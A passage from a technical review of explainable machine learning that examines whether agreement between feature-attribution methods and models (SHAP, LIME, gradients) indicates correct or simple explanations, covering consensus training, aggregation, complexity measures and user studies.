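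The comparison between trees and logistic regression also mixes differences between models with differences between SHAP algorithms. The study used TreeSHAP for the ensembles and KernelSHAP, with 1,000 samples, for logistic regression, so some of the low correlations between trees and logistic regression may come from the change of algorithm. On identical data splits, the explanations of two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000. With default settings, XGBoost uses every row and feature for each tree, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. The correlation therefore doesn't show that explanations generally stay the same when a model is retrained.

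The study proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation among several models' explanations of the same case. When the score for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. The score therefore predicts further agreement, but the study could not test whether the explanations were correct because it had no true explanations to compare them with.

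In a theorem published in May 2026, Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if some model scores feature $j$ above feature $k$ and another scores $k$ above $j$. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher score in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense.)

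The proof is short. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first. If the ranking is stable, it puts that feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model with the opposite order. The proof has also been verified by computer. Pairs of models with opposite orders are likely when features are correlated, because a model can rely on either of two near-substitutes.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, using random samples of rows and features so that the random seed would affect each model. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one such pair was unstable, meaning that more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. In a well-known breast-cancer dataset, for example, tumour perimeter and tumour area correlate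 at 0.98, and 48% of models ranked them in the minority order.

A dataset counts as unstable if it has just one unstable pair of features, which happens easily when there are many features. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and some of these pair features that hardly matter, so their order is mostly noise. The share of unstable datasets was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more. The 68% figure therefore doesn't mean that the leading features change places in two thirds of datasets.

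The most important features can change from one model to another, though. Caraker and colleagues compared 25 models in a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated kinds of income. For 43.2% of refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. Comparing attribution methods on only one of those models would not reveal this. SHAP and permutation importance could agree completely that salary matters more than bonuses, even if both would rank bonuses higher after the model was retrained.

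Correlation between features does not by itself make their importance ranking unstable. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features, one with a correlation of 0.86, but no unstable pairs. One feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important than the other, so their order was the same in every model. Where the order does change between models, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting near-equal features as tied. The average describes what such models tend to learn, but it may not describe the model that a bank uses.

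### Agreement between models as a guide to the data

Cross-model agreement is more useful when researchers want to learn about the data. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business research papers that use SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treat the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. They then tested this practice on the 81 simulated datasets described earlier, using ten models of nearly equal accuracy for each dataset.

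Two measures compare the explanations with the true process. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the explanation's ranking of the features and the true ranking. Direction alignment is how often the explanation correctly indicates whether changing a feature raises or lowers the outcome. The table shows how well agreement between models predicted each measure.

| Method | Kind of agreement between models | Correlation with strength alignment | Correlation with direction alignment |
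|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.02 | 0.13 |

When equally accurate models gave similar SHAP rankings, those rankings were usually close to the true one. This is the strongest evidence here that agreement can predict correctness. It fits the argument from independent witnesses, because models from different families can make different mistakes about which features matter. Agreement was a much weaker guide to the direction of a feature's effect. For SHAP, similarity between the models' explanations was no better a guide to direction than similarity between their predictions.

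The result does not apply to several methods used on one model. If that model has learned the wrong relationship, every method that describes it correctly will report the wrong relationship. Wang and colleagues also calculated the true rankings for SHAP and LIME by applying each method to the generating process. A flaw in a method would therefore affect both the true ranking and the model's ranking, and could cancel out. Their test measures mistakes in what the models learned and largely leaves out mistakes in how SHAP or LIME describes a model.

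Wang and colleagues present low agreement as a warning sign, but they do not treat high agreement as a guarantee that an explanation is correct. Averaging the explanations of the ten models improved alignment somewhat, but the explanations for some datasets were still badly misaligned. Ten models trained on the same data can share a mistake that comes from those data. Explanations were also less well aligned when the true process contained more interactions or nonlinear terms, although these effects were smaller than that of correlated features. Neither property consistently reduced cross-model agreement, so an analyst who relied on agreement would have had little warning of this misalignment.

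## What happens when agreement is produced on purpose

The studies described so far compared models that differed in several ways at once, so they could not isolate the effect of agreement. Raising agreement deliberately is a better test. If agreement measured how easy a model is to explain, raising it should make the model easier to explain. Jukić and colleagues raised it as a side effect of penalties designed to make attention weights more faithful. Other researchers have trained models specifically to increase agreement, or have merged the scores of several methods into one ranking.

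### Training a network for agreement

Schwarzschild and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. With $\ell_{\text{task}}$ for the ordinary prediction loss, and $s$ and $p$ for the Spearman and Pearson correlations between two methods' scores, the loss is in effect

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\big[\mu(1-s)+(1-\mu)(1-p)\big]$$

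Taken literally, the published formula would reward disagreement because it adds the correlations themselves, so the signs are corrected here. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. The weight $\mu$ divides the penalty between the two correlations and was 0.75 in most runs.

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, guided by derivatives, and ranks have no useful derivative. If a feature's score rises from 0.27 to 0.29 while the next-highest score is 0.30, its rank stays the same, but at 0.31 it jumps one place. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore used a soft ranking, which gives fractional ranks that change smoothly with the scores.

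The two methods in the penalty also had to be differentiable, which ruled out LIME and SHAP. The paper used the plain gradient and integrated gradients. If its version of integrated gradients left out the usual multiplication by each feature's distance from its baseline, as the paper's description and some of its results suggest, the two methods were closely related before training began.

They trained networks with three hidden layers on three two-class datasets: bank marketing (six features), Californian house prices (seven) and electricity prices (seven). They then measured agreement between every pair of six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on unseen cases.

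Agreement also rose between pairs of methods that the penalty did not include. On the housing data, with $\lambda=0.5$, pairwise rank agreement rose from 87% to 96% between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME (Kendall's tau rose from 0.12 to 0.58). Unrelated rankings would average 50%, so SmoothGrad and LIME had initially agreed only slightly more often than chance.

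The cost in accuracy varied by dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on test cases.

| Dataset | Linear model | Network, λ = 0 | Network, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| California housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues call a loss of accuracy acceptable as long as the network still beats a linear model, since otherwise one might as well use the linear model. The electricity network did well by this standard, losing about 15% of its lead over the linear model, while the housing network lost half. When the penalty used only the Pearson correlation, the housing network's accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

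The networks with $\lambda=0.5$ also trained for 50 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the ordinary networks. Longer training might explain some of the difference in agreement, but it is unlikely to explain the whole increase from 56% to 79%.

### Random features

A network could satisfy the penalty by making every method's scores uninformative in the same way. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones, retrained the networks, and counted how often at least one random feature appeared in a method's top five. Each cell shows the percentage for ordinary training, followed by the percentage for $\lambda=0.5$.

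| Method | Bank marketing | California housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 21.2 | 11.8 / 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 / 12.0 | 8.7 / 20.4 | 16.0 / 9.5 |
| Plain gradient | 1.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 4.0 / 1.7 |
| Gradient times input | 43.2 / 34.9 | 24.8 / 25.9 | 15.8 / 8.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 6.8 / 3.1 |

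Random rankings would fail this test about 99% of the time, so the explanations had not turned into noise. They improved on two of the datasets, but on the housing data five of the six methods got worse, and SHAP's failures more than doubled. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that training for agreement did not corrupt the explanations, but the housing results support that conclusion less well than the other results do.

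The test is also lenient. With six real features, a method passes if its top five are all real, in any order. It could rank the least important real feature first and still pass. The results rule out agreement on noise, but they don't show that the methods agreed on the right order.

### Agreement and linearity

Training for agreement might simply push a network towards a linear model. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues picked three test cases at random and fitted a linear function to the network's output on the plane through them in input space, repeating this for ten planes. The average error of the fit fell as $\lambda$ rose, so the networks did seem to become more linear.

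They then trained networks without the penalty but with increasing weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a network's weights towards zero. On the electricity data, the error of the linear fit fell by a similar amount, so the networks had become simpler by the study's own measure, but agreement between the attribution methods hardly changed. This casts doubt on the idea that agreement measures simplicity.

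However, this error is in the units of the network's output, which weight decay tends to shrink. If every output halves, the error halves too, even though the function keeps the same shape. Dividing the error by the spread of the outputs would show whether either kind of training straightened the function.

Even exact linearity wouldn't guarantee agreement. For the linear model $3a+2b+c$ at $a=0.1$, $b=0.5$, $c=2$, the gradient and SHAP rank the features in opposite orders, as shown earlier. Suppose training changes the model to $100a+10b+0.1c$. The gradients are then 100, 10 and 0.1, and the SHAP scores, with a baseline of zero, are 10, 5 and 0.2. Both methods now rank the features $a$, $b$, $c$, so rho has risen from −1 to 1. The new model is no easier to explain than the old one. The methods agree because its weights are far enough apart that multiplying them by the features' values doesn't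 change their order.

Consensus training may work partly in this way, or by making the network rely on fewer features, which would make it simpler. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested neither possibility. They consider agreement useful in practice because the choice of method matters less when the methods agree, but they do not claim that agreement in itself makes a model more interpretable.

### Merging the scores of several methods

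Aggregation combines several methods' scores into a single explanation, so the user no longer sees any disagreement. Because it doesn't change the model, it can't make the model simpler.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) describes several ways to combine explanations. One is to find the explanation closest to all the given ones. With squared distance, this is the average score of each feature, and with absolute distance, it is the median. For rankings, the Kemeny-Young rule picks the order that reverses the fewest pairs in total. For the three rent rankings given earlier, it picks the reference ranking, which differs from each of the others by two pairs.

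Bhatt and colleagues also choose an aggregate by its own properties, and agreement is not among them. They optimise for low sensitivity, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations, or for low complexity. If $P_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total absolute score, complexity is the entropy

$$-\sum_i P_i\ln P_i$$

An explanation's complexity is zero when one feature gets all the credit and highest when all features share it equally. Averaging explanations can increase complexity. For example, (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a complexity of zero, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest complexity possible for two features.

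They therefore wrote two procedures that search for a less complex explanation. The first moves from each explanation towards the average, one feature at a time, as long as complexity falls, and also searches outwards from the average. The second repeatedly looks for the least complex mixture of two explanations. For one image of a handwritten digit, the simplest single explanation had a complexity of 3.69, while the first procedure reached 3.58 and the second 3.21. These figures measure only the complexity of the explanations, and the network that classified the digit was the same throughout.

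To lower sensitivity, Bhatt and colleagues averaged over cases instead of methods. They replaced each case's SHAP scores with a weighted average of its nearest neighbours' scores. On a dataset of hospital patients, average sensitivity fell from 0.47 to 0.31 and complexity rose from 2.33 to 2.61. They did not report whether the smoothed explanations were still faithful, which matters because each patient's explanation was now calculated from other patients' scores.

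They also prove that the error of an averaged explanation is at most the average error of the explanations it combines, and conclude that aggregating does better than using one method alone. That conclusion is too strong, because one of the methods can be more accurate than the average. For example, if a feature's correct score is 5 and two methods give it 5 and 9, the average is 7, which is worse than the first method's score.

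*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact version of the result for quality measures based on squared error. The error of a weighted average equals the average error of the methods minus the spread of their scores around it. In the example, the methods' squared errors are 0 and 16, which average 8. The spread is 4, so the combined score has a squared error of 4. If both methods had given 9, the spread would be zero and the combined score's squared error would be 16.

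Aggregation improves on the average method most when the methods disagree, and not at all when they agree perfectly. It also can't remove an error that all the methods share.

Decker and colleagues combine attribution methods using weights chosen separately for each prediction to optimise a given criterion. They tested this on image classifiers with seven gradient-based methods. The best combination depended on the criterion. For the network VGG16, the least sensitive single method had an average sensitivity of 0.515, and a plain average of all seven had 0.596. Weights optimised for low sensitivity gave 0.424, but weights optimised for faithfulness gave 0.644.

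### Consensus rankings since 2025

In *WISCA*, Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025) tested consensus rankings on data where the relevant features were known. They built six datasets with 10 to 75 features, of which only three or four determined the outcome, and trained six kinds of model on each dataset. They then combined the scores of methods such as LIME, SHAP and permutation importance in several ways, and checked whether the relevant features ranked highest.

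WISCA, the formula the paper proposes, rescales all scores to the range 0 to 1 and gives more weight to cases that the model predicts confidently. For a predicted probability $q$, the weight is $1-4q(1-q)$, which is 0 at $q=0.5$ and 0.96 at $q=0.99$. WISCA ranked the relevant features first in four of the six datasets and was the best formula, though not perfect, in a fifth. Counting how often each feature appeared near the top also worked well, except where one of the models was poor. The geometric mean failed badly because a single score of zero makes the product zero.

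WISCA's rankings were closest to those of whichever single method best identified the relevant features, usually permutation importance or random forest importance scores. The consensus thus roughly matched the best method without clearly improving on it, which is still useful to an analyst who doesn't know in advance which method is best.

However, a consensus correlates highly with its components partly because it is built from them. If $m$ methods give uncorrelated scores on the same scale, each method's correlation with their average is $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.71 for two methods and 0.41 for six.

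Banegas-Luna and colleagues also tried WISCA on cervical cancer data. For two of the six models, the consensus gave high importance to the patient's identification number. If those models did rely on that number, the consensus was right and exposed a defect in them.

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) scored LIME, SHAP and Anchor (which explains a prediction with a rule) on complexity, stability and faithfulness, and gave the better methods more influence on the combined ranking. They tested this on random forests for five datasets, using at most ten cases per dataset, and ranked the four explanations from 1 (best) to 4.

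In the main comparison, the aggregate's average rank for faithfulness ranged from 1.8 to 3.0, and SHAP's from 1.9 to 2.5. Outside one breast-cancer dataset, none of the differences in faithfulness was statistically significant. SHAP alone was the most stable on every dataset.

The aggregate did best on complexity, but that score is flawed because it depends only on the set of ranks in an explanation. Without ties, every ranking of ten features contains the ranks 1 to 10, so only ties can make one explanation score better than another. When Chatterjee and colleagues used a different rule to combine the rankings, the aggregate dropped from first or second place on complexity to last or nearly last.

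*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) tests more directly whether agreement itself contributes anything. It uses integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation to rank internal units of language models instead of input features. One test removes the units ranked least important and measures how badly the model then predicts text, so lower numbers are better. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

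| Units chosen by | Score after removal |
|---|---|
| Relevance propagation alone | 830 |
| Its ranks averaged with shuffled ranks from integrated gradients | 119 |
| Its ranks averaged with the real ranks | 66.1 |
| Treating only its exclusive picks as important | 28.0 |
| Both methods ranking the unit near the bottom | 10.7 |

The real average beat the shuffled one, so the second method added information. But most of the improvement over relevance propagation alone also appeared with shuffled ranks, which contain no information about individual units. In the two best results, agreement that a unit was unimportant was very informative, but for important units it was better to keep those that only one method had picked.

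Applied work seldom has such controls. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) merges several methods' rankings of the electrodes used to detect depression from brain recordings, and gives each electrode an "agreement-confidence" score. The paper cautions that the methods varied. The score alone can't show whether the methods agree because an electrode matters or because the methods are similar.

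Some aggregates combine different models instead of different methods. *Beyond single-model XAI* averages attributions from a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model, and presents the cancelling of opposite signs as an advantage. But if two models rely strongly on a feature in opposite directions, the average can be zero, as it is for a feature neither uses. Caraker and colleagues have a better case for averaging, since any fixed ranking of two interchangeable features contradicts half the models.

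*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) does something similar with written explanations, keeping only the claims that appear in more than half of them. The gains level off as more explanations are added, because the set of majority claims stops changing. If 60% of such explanations contain the same mistake, adding more only makes the mistake more likely to be kept.

### Agreement as a target

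The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how this can happen to a score that was valid at first. Researchers show that the score tracks quality in one set of systems. Others then build new systems to raise the score, but nobody has checked whether it still tracks quality in those.

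Suppose half of 100 ordinarily trained networks are simple, and the methods agree on 40 of the 50 simple ones and 10 of the 50 complicated ones. Agreement is then evidence of simplicity, since 80% of the networks that show it are simple. If consensus training produces agreement on all 100 without simplifying any, that figure falls to 50%, and agreement no longer provides any information about simplicity.

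Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, observed something similar with a different target. They trained sentiment classifiers to make one attribution method's scores match the words people consider relevant, then examined the same classifiers with other methods. They used AUC, on a scale of 0 to 100, to measure how well the scores separated the relevant words from the rest.

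When Ferreira and colleagues trained on the attention weights of the network's top layer, that method's AUC rose from 35.6 to 78.6. The AUCs of two methods that trace information through all the layers changed much less, one from 59.0 to 64.5 and the other from 58.5 to 58.4. The top layer had changed, but the classifier still relied on much the same words, which they call "hacking" the loss.

Training on a measure that covers all the layers, and forcing its loss to be low, did raise the other methods' scores substantially. The AUC of the two tracing methods reached 87.9 and 76.9. But changing what the classifier relied on lowered its F1 score from 94.4 to 91.1.

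By this standard, Schwarzschild and colleagues' results are fairly good. Their gains extended to LIME and SHAP, which were not in the penalty, so the networks had not merely learned to satisfy two formulas. But methods outside the penalty can also give misleading results. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) notes that many standard methods can be made to understate the importance of a protected attribute, such as sex or race, while the model's output hardly changes. If several methods understate it, they will agree on a ranking that hides the discrimination.

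Scores for explanation quality can also be manipulated. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, wrapped text classifiers in a program that recognises when words have been removed from a text for scoring and adjusts the classifier's confidence only then. The scores rose dramatically, although the predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stayed the same.

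A score can remain meaningful even when it is optimised directly. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches for the explanation that scores best on two measures of faithfulness, then evaluates it on four others. The explanation was competitive on three of them. Random explanations scored best on the fourth, which suggests that measure was flawed.

Consensus training should also be tested on a measure that was not part of its target. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked agreement among other attribution methods, but this does not show that the networks are easier to explain. Showing that would require a measure other than agreement, such as whether people make better judgements about the trained networks, an experiment their paper leaves to future work.

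## Other ways to measure how hard a model is to explain

Researchers can measure how hard a model is to explain without comparing attribution methods. Some measures are calculated from the explanation or the model itself, and others come from testing what people understand. Two models from an earlier section show how the calculated measures differ. Both have six independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. The additive model is $1.5a+1.5b+c+d+0.5e+0.5f$, and the interaction model is $3ab+2cd+ef$.

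| Measure | Additive model | Interaction model |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho between SHAP and permutation importance | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of the SHAP scores | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Features used | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction strength | 0 | 1 |
| Main effect complexity | 1 | undefined |
| Variance reproduced by the best linear surrogate | 100% | 0% |
| Variance reproduced by the best four-leaf tree | 64% | 64% |
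| Terms in the formula | 6 | 3 |
| Leaves in an exact decision tree | 64 | 64 |

The additive model is much simpler as measured by interaction strength and the linear surrogate, but the interaction model is simpler as measured by the number of terms. Most of the other measures, including agreement, don't distinguish between the two models.

### Entropy

The entropy of an attribution, defined in the previous section, measures how widely the explanation spreads credit among the features. Bhatt and colleagues argue that people can't process much information at once, so an explanation that gives every feature equal credit may be too hard to understand even if it is faithful. For six features, the maximum entropy is ln 6, or 1.79, so a value of 1.70 means the credit is almost evenly spread.

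Entropy measures a property of the explanation and can be misleading about the model. A model that averages ten similar features has the maximum entropy, although one sentence can describe it completely. A model with a single feature always has zero entropy, even if its prediction rises and falls twenty times as that feature increases. Entropy also depends on the attribution method. For the linear model $3a+2b+c$ at the input used earlier, the entropy is 1.01 for the gradient and 0.88 for SHAP.

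No published study seems to compare entropy with cross-method agreement. The two measures could conflict. If a few features receive nearly all the credit, entropy is low, but noise in the order of the other features can lower rho.

### Features, interactions and curves

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes three measures that need only the model's predictions. The first is the number of features the model uses. For each feature, the procedure takes a sample of rows, replaces the feature's values with others from the data, and counts the feature if any prediction changes. In a test on decision trees that predict Boston house prices, the count was off by 0.28 features on average with 10 rows and exact with 500.

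The second measure, interaction strength, is the share of the variation in the predictions that separate effects can't reproduce. Molnar and colleagues estimate the main effect $f_j$ of each feature with accumulated local effects. This technique moves the feature in small steps, averages the resulting changes in the prediction over cases near each step, and adds up the averages. With $f_0$ for the average prediction,

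$$\text{IAS}=\frac{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-f_0-\sum_j f_j(x_{ij})\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-f_0\big)^2}$$

The third measure, main effect complexity, is the average number of coefficients needed to describe a main effect. The procedure approximates each curve with straight segments until they account for 95% of its variance, and then counts the coefficients, $\text{MEC}_j$. A straight line counts as 1. With $V_j$ for the variance of the main effect,

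$$\text{MEC}=\frac{\sum_j V_j\,\text{MEC}_j}{\sum_j V_j}$$

In the interaction model every $V_j$ is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Molnar and colleagues applied the measures to several models trained on four datasets. These are some of their results for a superconductor dataset with 81 features.

| Model | Squared error | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
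|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 337 | 81 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Boosted additive model | 360 | 14 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Decision tree with two levels | 418 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Random forest | 167 | 81 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

The two-level tree has nearly the same interaction strength as the forest, although anyone can read the tree at a glance. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises because the measures ignore how the model is built. Interaction strength also combines all interactions into one number, whether they involve two features or ten. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) focuses instead on the number of features in the largest interaction, because people struggle to visualise a function of many variables. That number is 2 for the interaction model.

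*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that a model with few features, few interactions and few effects that switch between rising and falling isn't necessarily simple. But if it has no interactions and its effects only rise, a reader can summarise it by saying that raising any feature raises the prediction.

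Molnar and colleagues did not compare their measures with agreement, but the theory described earlier links agreement to one of them, interaction strength. If features are independent and interact only in pairs, the average squared distance between the SHAP and permutation scores, as Laberge and colleagues define them, is half the interaction strength times the variance of the predictions. Rank correlation doesn't follow this rule, as the earlier examples showed.

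### Surrogates

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the original model's predictions. Its fidelity is the share of the variation in those predictions that it reproduces. With $s$ for the surrogate,

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-s(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-f_0\big)^2}$$

Interaction strength is therefore 1 minus the fidelity of the surrogate that sums the main effects. *midr* (2025) describes software that searches for the best surrogate made of effects that each involve at most $m$ features. For the interaction model, the best surrogate reproduces nothing with $m=1$ and everything with $m=2$.

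Fidelity depends on the kind of surrogate. A linear surrogate separates the two example models completely, but a four-leaf tree that splits on $a$ and $b$ reproduces 64% of the variance of each. A standard tree-fitting algorithm might not find that tree for the interaction model, because no single split reduces the error. The best surrogate may also not be unique, as *midr* notes, so two people could explain the same model differently with equal fidelity.

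The weight-decay test by Schwarzschild and colleagues comes closest to comparing fidelity with agreement. In that test, the error of a linear fit fell but agreement hardly changed. Shrinking outputs may explain part of the drop in error.

### Model size

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) lists tree depth, the number of rules and the number of non-zero coefficients as measures of size. These measures work best for comparing models of the same family. The interaction model's formula has half as many terms as the additive model's, but both models need 64 leaves as decision trees because every feature affects every prediction.

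One alternative is to count what a reader has to inspect. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) does this for CALM, an additive model in which a feature's curve can change with the value of another feature. On classification datasets, CALM added an average of 7.9 curves to the usual one per feature. Of two models that include interactions between pairs of features, EB²M added 15.2 pairs and NODE-GA²M added 97.7. These counts don't reflect that a jagged curve is harder to read than a straight line.

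In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) measure interpretability by computational difficulty instead of size. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about why its models classified an input as they did are computationally easier to answer. Under standard assumptions, they prove that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks. Their results don't clearly rank linear models against decision trees, and apply to classes of models rather than to two particular networks.

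Researchers have compared agreement with model size more directly than with the other measures. Krishna et al. and Jukić et al. both found less agreement for larger models in some comparisons, but the models they compared also differed in architecture and training.

Some evidence suggests that the size of an explanation affects its readers. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants found that larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, asked 56 teachers to rate explanations of models that predict student success. A model that used only a few features for each student scored 3.78 out of 5 overall, and an additive network that used all the features scored 3.20.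 These ratings don't show which model the teachers understood better.

### How data scientists respond to disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies, all of whom used local attribution methods in their work. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often see the methods disagree. When asked what counts as disagreement, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned different signs, 18 mentioned a different order among the top features, and 16 mentioned a different order among particular features they cared about. The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so these figures may be higher than they would be among data scientists in general.

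In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews, to choose between conflicting explanations. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on COMPAS, the dataset about criminal defendants. The researchers had picked pairs with high disagreement on their own measures, but in 32% of responses the participants said the two explanations mostly or completely agreed.

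When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick one of the two methods or answer that it depends. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. In 33% of cases, the reason was that they believed one method was better in general, for example because of its theory or because it was newer. In 32%, one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they considered LIME or SHAP more suitable for tabular data.

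Fourteen participants said they ran into disagreements between methods in their daily work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve the conflict. The main reasons participants gave were about the methods or their own expectations, not how complicated the network was. So these users treated disagreement as a problem of choosing a method rather than a measurement of the model.

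### Fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on the people who would use them. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online payments that a random forest had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. They first saw 200 transactions without the model's score, then 200 with the score, and finally 300 for each explanation method (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter), with both the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six most important of 111 features.

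On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their six features, LIME and SHAP 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%. Two random sets of six would share 5.4%, so all three pairs agreed much more than they would by chance, though far from completely. LIME's explanations varied little from case to case. They used only 34 features in the whole experiment, and one of those features appeared in 89.7% of them.

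Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and 500 transactions per condition. They used the real fraud rate of 15% instead of the first experiment's 50%, and let analysts pass suspicious cases to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

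| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| With model score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| With score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| With score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 |
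| With score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| With score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 |

In 2021, analysts were more accurate with an explanation than with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 2022, the real explanations made analysts slower without making them more accurate, and the fake ones did about as well. Accuracy is a weak measure at a fraud rate of 15%, since an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, but a measure of lost revenue didn't show a benefit either. The analysts always saw the explanations last, which may have affected the results of both experiments.

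Neither experiment found a significant difference in accuracy between the three methods, even though their explanations overlapped little. The 2021 samples were only large enough to detect differences of about 15 percentage points. The analysts saw one explanation at a time, so the results can't show how they would have reacted to conflicting explanations. Jesus and colleagues could have checked whether analysts did better on transactions where the methods agreed, but they reported overlap and accuracy separately.

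### Understanding, preference and trust

Studies that measure understanding often use forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and predict what the model will do. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) found that the explanations people prefer can differ from those that best help them predict the model's output. Participants rated LIME above integrated gradients on every criterion except satisfaction. But integrated gradients helped them most to predict the classifier's output, although they were less confident when using it.

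Trust can also fall as understanding rises. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations of biased models. LIME had the highest comprehension score, 41.2, and a trust score of 50.2. Plots of how the prediction changes with one feature had a comprehension score of 23.9 but the highest trust score, 58.3. People who understood an explanation better noticed more bias, and those who noticed more bias trusted the model less.

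In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people explanations whose correctness they controlled. Each participant saw curves with a highlighted region and had to predict whether a simulated AI would put each curve in class A or B. The right answer depended on whether a particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch, depending on the participant's group.

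The groups predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the decisions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, and the last two did not differ meaningfully. Small differences between explanations may therefore matter little to readers, even if they lower a measure of agreement. Even with perfectly correct explanations, only 14 of 51 participants could describe the pattern that determined the class.

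Few studies have tested how people react to conflicting explanations. Swamy interviewed 20 learning scientists and found that they trusted models less as the models' explanations diverged, but did not hold human assistants to the same standard. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues conclude from case studies that agreement can help users identify a model's behaviour with greater confidence. But greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. In the 2022 fraud experiment, analysts were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but their decisions were no better with LIME.

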